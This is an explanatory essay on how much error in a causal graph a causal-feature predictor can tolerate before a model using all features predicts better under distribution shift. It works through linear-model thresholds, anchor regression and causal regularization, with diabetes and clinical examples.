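# How much causal-graph error a predictor built on causal features can tolerate before a model using all features does better

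## Why should a model that uses only direct causes survive a change of domain?

Distribution shift is a difference between the population a predictive model was trained on and the population it is used on. Accuracy usually drops when, for example, a hospital adopts a risk score that another hospital built, or a welfare office applies last decade's model to this year's claimants. One proposal for limiting the drop is to predict the outcome from its direct causes alone, on the reasoning that causes produce their effects in the same way wherever the data come from. This requires knowing the direct causes, but Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that causal graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete. The proposal's practical value therefore depends on how much error in the graph it can tolerate.

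### A causal graph for diabetes

One of the 16 tasks in Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) is to predict from 25 features whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, when the training and test populations differ by race. Based on the medical literature, they judged education, former smoking, sex and marital status to be causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke to be conditions that diabetes makes more likely. Many features were hard to classify. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also add weight.

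A causal graph records such judgements as arrows. An arrow runs from one variable to another if forcing the first to take a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of the second's values. The arrows must not form a loop. In the diabetes graph, arrows run from education and former smoking to diabetes, so those two variables are its parents. Another arrow runs from diabetes to high blood pressure, which is therefore a child of diabetes, also called an anti-causal feature. A causal-feature predictor is a model trained only on the variables that someone believes are the target's parents. An all-feature model is trained on every recorded column.

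A target's parents alone are usually not enough for the best prediction within a single population. The ideal set is the Markov boundary, which *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) defines as the target's parents, its children and the children's other parents. Once a model has these, no other variable adds information about the target. If the table also recorded salt intake, which raises blood pressure but does not cause diabetes, it would be one of these other parents. Salt intake alone would not help predict diabetes. But among people with high blood pressure, those who eat little salt are more likely to have diabetes, because salt is a less likely explanation for their blood pressure. A causal-feature predictor ignores both blood pressure and salt intake, so its in-domain error, meaning its error on new people from the training population,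 is usually higher than that of an all-feature model, which can use both.

### What the shift disturbs

The benefit of restricting a predictor to causal features depends on where a shift enters the graph. Butler and colleagues represent a shift as an extra node with arrows into the variables it affects. In their lung cancer example, smoking causes the disease, and the disease causes weight loss. If a health service widens its screening, doctors find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight, so the arrow from the screening policy points to weight loss.

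Blood pressure can also stop predicting diabetes when the population changes. In an invented example, 10% of a population has diabetes, and high blood pressure affects 60% of diabetics and 30% of everyone else. A person with high blood pressure then has an 18% chance of being diabetic, against 6% for a person without it. In a second population, doctors treat diabetics' blood pressure early, so only 30% of them still have a high reading, the same as everyone else. The chance of diabetes is now 10% with or without high blood pressure. A model that learned the first pattern will give wrong risks for nearly everybody in the second population, although diabetes is just as common there and arises in the same way.

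### The invariance argument

The argument for parents starts from an equation for the target:

$$Y = f(X_{PA}, \varepsilon)$$

Y is the target, X_PA is its parents, f is the mechanism that turns parents into target, and ε is noise, meaning everything else that affects Y. An intervention on another variable replaces that variable's equation, for example by changing how people come to smoke or how doctors treat blood pressure. Y's own equation stays the same unless someone intervenes on Y. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the requirement to three conditions: f is the same in every population, the noise has the same distribution in every population, and the noise is independent of the parents. People with the same values of X_PA therefore have the same distribution of outcomes everywhere, even if those values are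 far more common in one place than in another.

The idea is old, and *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formalising it. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proved it for linear models under interventions on any variables except the target. They wanted to use it in reverse, to discover causes by searching for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same across experiments.

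For prediction, the consequence is a statement about the worst case. In a linear model, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, write it as

$$b_{causal} = \arg\min_{b}\ \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}}\ E_F\left[(Y - X^{\top} b)^2\right]$$

where X holds all the features, b is a list of coefficients for them, and the class of distributions contains every population that some intervention on the features could produce. In words: for each candidate list of coefficients, find the population in which its squared error is largest, then choose the candidate whose largest error is smallest. The winner has the true causal coefficients on the parents and zeros everywhere else.

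A short calculation shows why. Let an intervention set all the features to fixed values a, children included, and write σ² for the variance of the noise. The target still follows its own equation, so the expected squared error of any candidate b is

$$\sigma^2 + \left((b_{causal} - b)^{\top} a\right)^2$$

With the causal coefficients, the second term is zero, so the error is σ² for every a. Any other b differs from the causal coefficients on at least one feature, and an intervention that shifts that feature far enough can make the error arbitrarily large. A model with a small weight on blood pressure therefore has unbounded worst-case error, however useful that weight was in training.

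The case for using only direct causes depends on how broad a class of interventions is allowed. Arjovsky (2019), in the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, shows that using only the direct parents is equivalent to being optimal in the worst case, but only if the class includes every intervention that leaves the target's mechanism unchanged. If fewer are allowed, other predictors become invariant as well. Rothenhäusler and colleagues add that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large, and that the causal coefficients, which guard against such extremes, can do much worse than ordinary least squares on the training distribution.

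Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, studied average performance in a linear model in which the target had several parents and one child, and the target's effect on the child varied at random between populations. If that effect averaged zero, the parents-only predictor did at least as well, on average over new populations, as least squares fitted to all features on the pooled training data. If it averaged something else, the parents-only predictor was guaranteed to do better on average only if the effect varied enough.

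### Four assumptions, and the one a graph error breaks

The guarantee for a fitted causal-feature predictor needs four things to be true:

- The table records every parent of the target.
- The mechanism that produces the target is the same in training and test populations.
- No hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that causes both the target and some recorded feature, links the target to its parents.
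- The features in the model are the true parents.

The condition about the mechanism is the hardest to check. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that it cannot be tested on training data, because it concerns a population nobody has seen yet, and they doubt that anything useful can be proved without an assumption of this kind. Butler and colleagues give an example where the condition failed in practice. The official definition of sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the label came to cover different patients, and no choice of features can protect a model from such a change.

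Hidden confounding can bias the coefficients when the model is fitted. Suppose that childhood poverty, which the survey did not record, both cuts schooling short and raises the risk of diabetes by another route. The regression coefficient on education then mixes the effect of schooling with the effect of poverty, and it changes between populations where poverty and schooling are related differently. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) notes that invariance can fail in this situation even for the true parent set. Under what Borriero and colleagues call "weak invariance", the causal equation still holds in every population, but its noise is no longer independent of the parents, so plain regression doesn't recover the coefficients. Some confounding is harmless, and in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026), Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated with other features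 as long as it is independent of the parents' joint contribution to the target.

The argument also doesn't require every parent to be recorded. If education affects diabetes only through diet, and the survey didn't record diet, education becomes a parent of diabetes in the graph of recorded variables. Borriero and colleagues prove that invariance still holds in such cases, as long as nothing intervenes on the unrecorded variable and there is no hidden confounding.

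An error in the graph violates only the last assumption on the list. The other three depend on the world and the survey, so even a perfect graph of the recorded variables would not make them true.

### Which mistakes matter

A missed cause is a true parent that the selected set leaves out, say former smoking. The model then predicts the average outcome over smokers and non-smokers with the same education, and the proportions in that average come from the training population. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, write this out for parents that nobody recorded, and the algebra is the same for a recorded parent that the model ignores:

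$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\, P_e(U \mid C)\, dU$$

Suppose a model includes some of the outcome's direct causes but omits others. The distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes is the same in every population, but the distribution of the omitted causes given the included ones may change. For example, if a model includes education but omits smoking history, and former smokers are more common in the test population at every level of education, its predictions will be too low. Even without a shift, the model is less accurate because the variation that smoking history would have explained becomes noise.

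A false cause is a variable wrongly selected as a parent of the target, and its effect on the predictor depends on what it really is. If it is a child of the target, as high blood pressure is of diabetes, the model gives it a weight fitted to the training population that may be wrong for every other. The child harms the predictor only if the shift changes its relationship to the target. According to *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), an invariance-seeking method recovers the target's parents, the children that the interventions leave untouched, and the parents of those children. So when blood pressure relates to diabetes in the same way in both populations, including it by mistake improves the predictor.

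Other false causes can be harmless, depending on which variables are in the model. A mother's schooling may influence her child's education, and through it the child's risk of diabetes, but it adds nothing once the model includes the child's own education and the other direct causes of diabetes. With enough data its coefficient goes to zero, and including it only adds a little estimation noise. If the model leaves out the child's own education, however, the mother's schooling starts to act as a proxy for it. Peters and colleagues warn that a set with indirect causes in place of direct ones may lose its invariance. Similarly, salt intake adds nothing until blood pressure is included, and then it gets a nonzero coefficient.

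A reversed edge at the target counts as either a missed cause or a false cause, so it doesn't need a separate category. Reversing the arrow from smoking to diabetes removes smoking from the parent set, so the model misses a cause. If the arrow from diabetes to blood pressure is reversed instead, the model includes blood pressure, a child of diabetes, as a false cause.

### Why counting wrong edges misleads

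Developers of causal-discovery algorithms usually score them by structural Hamming distance, which *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on causal discovery in time series, calls the most widely used metric in the literature. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) defines it as the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. Most of those edges don't matter to a predictor that uses only the target's direct causes. The diabetes table has 25 features and a target, so only 25 of its 325 pairs of variables include the target. An algorithm could get the other 300 pairs wrong and still find exactly the right parents, whereas a single mistake, reversing the arrow between diabetes and blood pressure, could produce a feature set with unbounded worst-case error.

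Peters and Bühlmann (2013) made a related criticism in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, using a graph of five variables. They compared two estimates of the graph, each with exactly one wrong edge. The estimate with an extra arrow gave the right answer for every intervention on a single variable, while the one with a reversed arrow could give eight wrong answers. Their alternative score counts those wrong answers and is zero exactly when the estimated graph contains every true arrow, with or without extras. A score of zero is also good for the predictor. When every true arrow is present, an extra parent of the target cannot be one of its effects, because the two arrows would form a loop. The extra parent must therefore be a bystander. Scores above zero are less useful here, since they again add up mistakes from all over the graph.

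A model trained on the features that a graph names as the target's parents can get some causes wrong and still predict better in the test population than a model trained on all features. The two models do equally well when the prediction error added by mistakes in the graph equals the error that the shift between populations adds to the all-feature model, minus the in-domain accuracy lost by using only the true parents. Mistakes matter according to how much prediction error they add, so missing one strong cause may do more harm than missing a dozen weak ones.

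## How strong must the shift be before even a correct set of causes wins?

Even with exactly the right direct causes, a causal-feature predictor is usually less accurate than an all-feature model until the population shifts far enough. A small linear model shows how large the shift must be. The thresholds below are calculations from that model, not published results, although Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analyse a very similar one in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*

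### One child that shifts

Let the target be a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and give it one child:

$$Y = \sum_j \beta_j X_j + \varepsilon, \qquad C = Y + \eta$$

The parents X_j are independent of each other and have variance 1. The noise terms ε and η also have variance 1 and are independent of everything else, and every variable has mean zero in the training population. For example, Y could be blood sugar and C blood pressure, both on convenient scales. The test population differs only in that the mean of the child C is higher by δ, so C = Y + η + δ. Both models have unlimited training data, so neither has estimation error.

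The causal-feature predictor uses the weighted sum of the parents. Its error is ε, so its expected squared error is 1 at every δ.

The all-feature model can do better in training. Subtracting the parents' contribution from C leaves ε + η. Half of the variance of that sum comes from ε, the part of Y that the parents don't explain, so the best guess for ε is half the sum. The model adds this guess to the parents' contribution. Its training error is then ε/2 − η/2, with an expected square of 0.5. In the test population the guess is off by a further δ/2, and the expected squared error becomes

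$$0.5 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

The two models tie at δ = √2, or about 1.41, where both have an error of 1. The all-feature model does better at a shift of 1, with an error of 0.75, and worse at a shift of 2, with an error of 1.5. At a shift of 5, its error is 6.75.

The threshold √2 is also the standard deviation of C among people with the same parent values, since ε + η has variance 2. The same rule holds for any single child. Let C = aY + η, where ε and η have variances σ² and τ². The variance of C given the parents is then v = a²σ² + τ². The all-feature model multiplies the part of C that the parents don't explain by k = aσ²/v. Using the child lowers the training error by k²v, and the shift raises the test error by k²δ². The k² cancels, so the models tie when δ² = v. A very informative child gets a large weight, which increases the benefit and the damage in the same proportion.

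So with a single child C, predicting from the parents alone does better once C's mean shifts by more than one standard deviation of C given the parents. This threshold is smaller than C's ordinary standard deviation because some of C's variation comes from the parents. For example, if the parents' contribution to Y has variance 2, C has a total variance of 4, and the threshold is 0.71 of C's ordinary standard deviation.

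### The general accounting

The same comparison works with any number of features and with an imperfect graph. Call the all-feature model's in-domain error A. Using only the true parents costs an extra G, the in-domain loss, so their error is A + G in both populations. Mistakes in the graph add E, the graph-error cost, which brings the causal-feature predictor's out-of-domain error to A + G + E. The shift adds H, the shift harm, to the all-feature model's error, which becomes A + H. The causal-feature predictor therefore wins when

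$$H > G + E$$

The tolerance, H − G, is the most prediction error that mistakes in the causal graph can add before the causal predictor does worse than the predictor using all features. In the model with one child, G is 0.5 and H is δ²/4.

| Shift δ | Error with the true parents | Error with all features | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
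| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

Where the tolerance is negative, the causal predictor does worse than the model using all features, even with a perfect graph. Beyond the tipping point, the tolerance grows quickly because H rises with the square of the shift. Going from δ = 2 to δ = 3 more than triples it.

The inequality assumes that the true parents predict equally well in both populations. If their prediction error rises, for instance because the outcome has become noisier, the increase must be added to the right-hand side.

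### Why several children raise the bar

Most tables record more than one effect of the target. Suppose there are m children, each equal to Y plus its own independent noise of variance 1. Subtracting the parents' contribution from each gives m noisy readings of ε, and the best guess for ε is their sum divided by m + 1. The all-feature model's in-domain error falls to 1/(m + 1), so G = m/(m + 1). If the children's means shift by δ₁, …, δₘ, the harm is

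$$H = \frac{(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_m)^2}{(m+1)^2}$$

With four children, G is 0.8. If only one of them shifts, H is δ²/25, and the causal-feature predictor does better only when δ exceeds √20, about 4.5. The threshold is this high because the shifted child has a weight of one fifth, which limits the damage, while the causal-feature predictor uses none of the four children. If all four shift together by the same amount, H is 16δ²/25 and the threshold drops to about 1.1.

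| Number of children | In-domain loss G | Threshold if one shifts | Threshold if all shift together | Threshold if each shifts up or down at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The last column compares average errors when all children shift by the same distance, each in an independent random direction. Opposite shifts partly cancel. If two of four children rise by δ and the other two fall by δ, the shifts cancel completely and the all-feature model's error does not increase.

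Kostin and colleagues analyse an example with two parents and two children, in which both parents and one child shift by t. The parents-only model has an error of 1 and the all-feature model has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which agrees with the formula above, so the two tie at t = √6, about 2.4. They also consider a third predictor, which keeps the parents and the child that doesn't shift. Its error is 1/2 at every t, so it beats the all-feature model once t exceeds √(3/2), about 1.2. In the model with four children, dropping only the shifted child beats using all features once the shift exceeds 1.1. The threshold of 4.5 is therefore mostly due to discarding three useful children whose means don't shift.

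### Shifts in other parts of the graph

So far only Y's children have shifted. If the parents' means shift instead, neither model's predictions get worse here, because both models have the right coefficients for the parents and the child moves only as much as Y does.

A shift in the target's own equation breaks the assumption that the target's mechanism stays the same, and it favours the all-feature model. Suppose Y rises by δ for reasons unrelated to its parents. The causal-feature predictor misses the whole change, so its error is 1 + δ². In the model with one child, C rises along with Y, so the all-feature model picks up half of the change and its error is 0.5 + δ²/4. The all-feature model therefore has the lower error at every δ.

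The link between target and child can also change strength, as when early treatment stopped diabetes from raising blood pressure. If C stops depending on Y altogether, the all-feature error in the one-child model is at least 1.25, and predicting from the parents alone gives a lower error. If the link only weakens, the all-feature predictor may still do better. When the parents' contribution to Y has variance 2, the link has to lose about 55% of its strength before the two predictors have equal error.

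Nastl and Hardt supplemented their comparisons on real data with a simulation that varied where the shift occurred and how large it was. They generated causal mechanisms at random, some linear with weights between −1 and 1 and others built from neural networks, and added standard normal noise. The task was to predict whether the target was above zero. For each mechanism, they drew 1,000 training samples, then tested on 1,000 samples after shifting the target, the features or the confounders by 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They fitted logistic regression to data from both kinds of mechanism, and also fitted a neural network to data from the neural mechanisms.

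In Nastl and Hardt's experiments, using all features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy except when a strong shift fell only on anti-causal features, in which case causal features won. The linear model predicts this pattern, although the match is qualitative. Nastl and Hardt measured classification accuracy, which limits how far a shift can lower the score, because even a model that gives everyone the same label is right about everyone who has that label. Their results come from example mechanisms on a single graph, so they don't provide a threshold that applies to other data.

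### When nobody knows the size of the shift

The size of a future shift is usually uncertain. In the one-child model the harm depends on δ², so average performance over many possible test populations depends on the average squared shift. Predicting from the parents gives the lower average error when that average exceeds 2. Suppose that one population in ten shifts by 5 and the others don't shift. The average squared shift is then 2.5, and the average error is 1 with the parents and 1.125 with all features, even though the parents give the higher error in nine populations out of ten.

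*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a similar split between average and worst-case performance in a linear model where the strength of one link varied. The predictor that used this unstable link did better than the stable predictor when the link's strength was within an interval around its training value, but deteriorated rapidly outside it. When the link's strength in the new population was drawn from a normal distribution centred on the training value, the unstable predictor was closer on average to the best achievable error as long as the standard deviation was below about 3.1. Its worst-case error was higher than the stable predictor's at every standard deviation tried.

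The same work found a comparable trade-off in 17,379 hourly records of weather and bicycle rentals. Random forests trained on one season predicted rentals in the other three, using either all the weather features or only humidity and wind speed. In new seasons the full model had the lower average squared error, 51 against 58, but its errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the two-feature model. An algorithm had picked those two features by looking for invariance across all four seasons, so the comparison is better evidence of how much accuracy is lost by requiring stability than of how well a model based on the true causes would predict.

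Labelled cases from the new population could show which model does better there. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to choose reliably between two models is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between their errors. The choice is therefore hardest near the tipping point, where the errors are nearly equal, but picking the wrong model there also adds the least error.

### Anchor regression: reducing a child's weight instead of removing it

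A causal-feature predictor gives every child a weight of zero. Anchor regression, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed, can shrink the weight without removing it. It needs an anchor, a recorded variable that helps explain why the training data vary and that nothing else in the system influences. An anchor might be the hospital or season each record came from. When it divides the data into separate environments, the method works as follows:

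1. Take a candidate list of coefficients b and compute the residuals, meaning the target minus the prediction.
2. In each environment e, compute the mean of the residuals, μ_e(b), and their variance around that mean, σ_e²(b).
3. Average the variances and the squared means over environments, weighting each environment by its share of the data, w_e.
4. Multiply the average squared mean by a tuning parameter γ, add the average variance, and choose the b that makes the total smallest.

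As a formula, this is

$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b \left[\sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\, \mu_e(b)^2\right]$$

A large mean residual in one hospital means the predictions are systematically too high or too low there, and γ sets the penalty for that. For a continuous anchor, such as the date, the penalty instead applies to the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor can predict.

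At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 it ignores differences between environments. As γ grows without limit, it approaches instrumental-variables regression, a standard method for estimating causal effects despite hidden confounding. Its coefficients then approach the causal ones if the anchor influences the target only through the features, is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and varies enough to determine every coefficient. Anchor regression's predictive guarantee does not need those conditions.

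In a linear model with additive shifts, the quantity minimised in step 4 exactly equals, for any b, the largest expected squared error over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions that the anchor produced in training, and their maximum size is proportional to √γ. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how large a shift to protect against.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with one feature X, a hidden confounder H and an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

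$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives 1.67, because X also carries information about H. If an intervention replaces A with a fixed shift t, these equations imply the following squared errors:

| Method | Coefficient of X | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
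| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient starts to predict better than least squares at t = 2, but it doesn't beat anchor regression with γ = 5 until t is about 3.5. Between these values, even an analyst who knew the causal effect exactly would predict better with the anchor regression coefficient.

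The one-child model behaves in the same way. Suppose the child's mean was 1 too high in half of the training data and 1 too low in the other half. Anchor regression then multiplies the unexplained part of C by 1/(2 + γ), and its largest error over shifts of up to √γ is 1 − 1/(2 + γ), which is always below the parents-only model's error of 1. With γ = 2, its error at a shift of √2 is 0.75, whereas the parents-only model and the original all-feature model both have an error of 1. Even ordinary least squares benefits from the varied training data. It gives the child a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, so the parents-only model does better only at shifts above 2, instead of above 1.41.

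### Limits of the guarantee

The protection covers only the kinds of shift that appeared in training, and extending it to a rare, large shift can reduce accuracy in the common environments. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) shows this with two features. In 90% of the data the first feature's mean shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second feature's mean shifts by 3. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10 to cover the rare shift, which widens the protected set in every direction and so lowers accuracy in the common environments. Londschien's version penalises the average squared mean residual over only the worst-affected fraction of environments. When that fraction is a tenth, γ = 1 is enough. Londschien also proves that the original guarantee still holds when noise levels differ between environments.

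Even the causal coefficient can predict poorly under large shifts if the shifts affect something other than the features. In a second example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift affects a hidden confounder. The direct causal effect predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift size, much as the target's parents did when the shift affected the target itself.

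Choosing γ is difficult in practice. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method and a tree-based extension to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. For predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a well-chosen γ above 1 reduced the squared error by roughly 1% to 3% on several databases left out of training. The tree-based version improved most, by about 3%, on a Chinese children's hospital very unlike the adult units it had trained on. The usual way to set γ is to leave out one training database at a time and see which value predicts it best. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which the researchers judged reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most different ones.

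### Causal regularization

Causal regularization makes a similar compromise by comparing prediction errors between environments. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, introduced it as a way to trade error in the training sample for guarantees outside it. Their version required a linear system and one environment free of interventions. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, remove both requirements. Their estimator minimises

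$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_1(b) + R_2(b)\right) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\, D(b)$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the squared errors in two training environments. The penalty D measures how far b is from coefficients at which a small change would alter the error by the same amount in both environments. Here γ = 0, not 1, gives least squares.

For prediction, the method assumes only that there are two environments in which the features and the target have finite variances. It minimises the worst-case error over all populations whose variances and covariances stay within a bound set by those two environments and γ. It gives no guarantee for populations outside that bound.

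The large-γ limit gives the causal coefficients only under much stronger conditions. The average of Y given its parents must be linear in them and identical in every environment. The average product of each feature with the causal residual must also stay the same across environments, and the two environments must differ in every direction of the feature space. In one example that breaks these conditions, the intervention shifts the target directly. The true coefficients are 1 for the parent and 0 for the child, but the method's coefficients approach 0.44 and −0.92 as γ grows. The most stable predictor relies heavily on the child because the child reflects the change in the target.

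Yang and colleagues create artificial environments by reweighting a single training population according to a model's own predictions, then penalise models whose squared error varies between those environments. This method recovers the causal function only if an extra condition holds, and data from one population alone cannot guarantee that it does.

Berarducci and colleagues tested their estimator, causal regularization, on single-cell gene activity data, predicting one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention and 1,120 cells in which experimenters had disturbed one of four predictor genes, then tested on 417 other interventions. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of them, mostly by small margins, while causal regularization did better in a minority, with some larger improvements. With only 100 training cells per environment, least squares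 had the lower error in 23%. Since the test interventions were the same both times, the reversal came from the amount of training data, which the population thresholds above leave out.

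## How many missed causes erase the advantage?

A causal-feature predictor can miss many weak causes and still beat an all-feature model if the shift is strong. In other cases, missing a single cause is enough to make it do worse. A missed cause here is a recorded column wrongly left out of the causal-feature predictor, so the all-feature model still uses it. All the numbers come from an extension of the linear model with one shifting child and are original calculations unless a source is named.

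### Independent causes that do not shift

In that model, the parents are independent with variance 1. A predictor that uses all the parents has an expected squared error of 1, while the all-feature model has an expected squared error of 0.5 + δ²/4 when the child's mean shifts by δ.

Suppose the causal-feature predictor misses a parent with weight 0.5. That parent's contribution to Y has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25, and the other parents carry no information about it. The lost variance therefore acts as extra noise and raises the error from 1 to 1.25. Every further missed parent of the same weight adds another 0.25. With k of them missing, the two models tie when

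$$1 + 0.25k = 0.5 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \delta^2 - 2$$

For other weights, the number at the tie is the tolerance, δ²/4 − 0.5, divided by the squared weight.

| Shift δ of the child | All-feature error | Missed causes at the tie, weight 0.25 each | Weight 0.5 each | Weight 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1.50 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 28 | 7 | 1.75 |
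| 4 | 4.50 | 56 | 14 | 3.5 |

At δ = 3, the causal predictor can miss six causes of weight 0.5 and still do better than the model using all features, but missing a seventh makes them equal. If the causes have weight 1, it can miss only one. Only the sum of the missed causes' squared weights matters, and the two models are equal when that sum reaches 1.75, as it does with one missed cause of weight 1 and three of weight 0.5.

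Wan and colleagues prove a more general version for linear Gaussian data, in a population that doesn't change. Omitting features adds error equal to the average squared size of the part of their contribution that can't be predicted from the remaining features. More training data does not reduce this error. They also warn that two selections with the same numbers of missed and added features can have very different errors, because the error depends on which features were missed or added.

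The number of causes the predictor can miss also depends on the rest of the table. With four children that all shift together by 3, the tolerance is 4.96, and the predictor can miss 19 causes of weight 0.5. If only one of the four shifts by 3, it does worse than the model using all features even when it misses none. Uncertainty about the shift can limit the number just as much. In the earlier example, where one population in ten shifts by 5, the two models have equal average error at half a missed cause, so missing one cause of weight 0.5 gives the causal-feature predictor the higher average error.

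### Missed causes that shift too

A missed cause adds more error if its own mean changes. The causal predictor leaves that cause out, so its predictions are off by the cause's weight times the shift. The all-feature model includes every parent, so its error stays at 0.5 + δ²/4.

If δ is again 3 and each missed parent, with weight 0.5, rises by one standard deviation, then missing two parents makes the causal model's predictions too low by 1 on average. Its error is 1 + 0.5 + 1² = 2.5, still below the all-feature model's 2.75. With three missing, the predictions are too low by 1.5 on average, and the error is 1 + 0.75 + 1.5² = 4.0. Three omissions are therefore enough to make the causal model worse than the all-feature model, whereas it took more than seven when the missed parents did not shift.

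Each additional missed cause increases the error by more than the last because the individual mistakes add up before they are squared. If the missed causes move in independent random directions, the mistakes partly cancel, and the average error rises by only 0.5 per missed cause.

| Shift δ of the child | Missed causes at the tie if they don't shift | If each shifts by 1, up or down at random | If all shift by 1 in the same direction |
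|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 23 | 11.5 | 4.3 |

The number grows roughly in proportion to δ in the last column and with δ² in the other two. Shifts in the same direction are plausible when one event changes several causes at once. For example, a recession might increase smoking, worsen diets and cut short some people's education, all of which would raise the risk of diabetes.

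In the table, the missed causes' shift stays at one standard deviation while the child's shift grows. If both grow together, a stronger shift may never give the causal-feature predictor the advantage. For example, if the predictor misses one parent of weight 0.5, and that parent shifts by the same δ as the child, its error is 1.25 + δ²/4. This is 0.75 above the all-feature model's error at every δ. The all-feature model gives the child a weight of 0.5, so both models make a systematic mistake of 0.5δ, but the all-feature model has less random error. If the missed parent shifts only half as far as the child, the causal-feature predictor has the lower error once δ exceeds 2, but if it misses two such parents, its error is higher at every δ.

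### A missed cause that is correlated with a kept one

So far the parents have been independent. Now let Y have two parents, X₁ and X₂, each with weight 1 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The predictor keeps X₁ and misses X₂.

In the training population, X₂ averages 0.5X₁, so people with a high X₁ also tend to have a high X₂. A regression of Y on X₁ alone therefore gives a coefficient of 1.5, which is X₁'s true weight of 1 plus 0.5 for the part of X₂'s effect that X₁ can predict. Economists call the extra 0.5 omitted-variable bias. *Long Story Short* (2021) defines this bias as the difference between the coefficient in a "short" regression, which lacks some variables, and in a "long" one, which has them. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result beyond linear regression, with a proof for models in which the effects of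 kept and omitted variables add up, and finds in simulations that the bias persists as the training set grows.

Within the training population the correlation helps. X₁ predicts a quarter of X₂'s variance, so missing X₂ adds only 0.75 to the error instead of 1. But if an intervention raises X₁ by t and leaves X₂ alone, the prediction rises by 1.5t and Y rises by only t. The error becomes

$$1 + 0.75 + (0.5t)^2$$

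At t = 3, the error of the causal model that omits X₁ is 1 + 0.75 + 2.25 = 4.0. The all-feature model has the right weights for X₁ and X₂, so shifting X₁ doesn't affect its error, which is 2.75 if the child also shifts by 3. Omitting one cause is therefore enough to make the causal model worse. If the child's shift stays at 3, the two models tie at t = 2. If X₁ and the child shift by the same amount, the all-feature model has lower error at every shift size.

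X₁ might move alone because people change it in response to the predictor. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer whose customers can add safety features to get a lower premium. The safety features do reduce claims. But suppose careful drivers tend to buy cars with more of them, and the insurer has left driving history out of the model. The model then attributes some of the benefit of careful driving to the safety features, so a reckless driver who adds them gets too large a discount.

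Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, split the error under an intervention into three terms, which give the same total here. Write f for the true effect of the kept features, g for the fitted predictor, and ξ for everything else that contributes to Y. Then

$$E[(Y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + E[\xi^2] + 2E[\xi(f-g)]$$

In the example, f is X₁, g is 1.5X₁ and ξ is X₂ plus the noise. At t = 3 the three terms are 2.5, 2 and −0.5, so the error is 4.0. The third term is negative because X₁ and X₂ are still correlated after everyone's X₁ rises by the same amount. If the intervention instead assigned X₁ at random, with mean 3 and variance 1, the correlation would disappear and the error would be 4.5.

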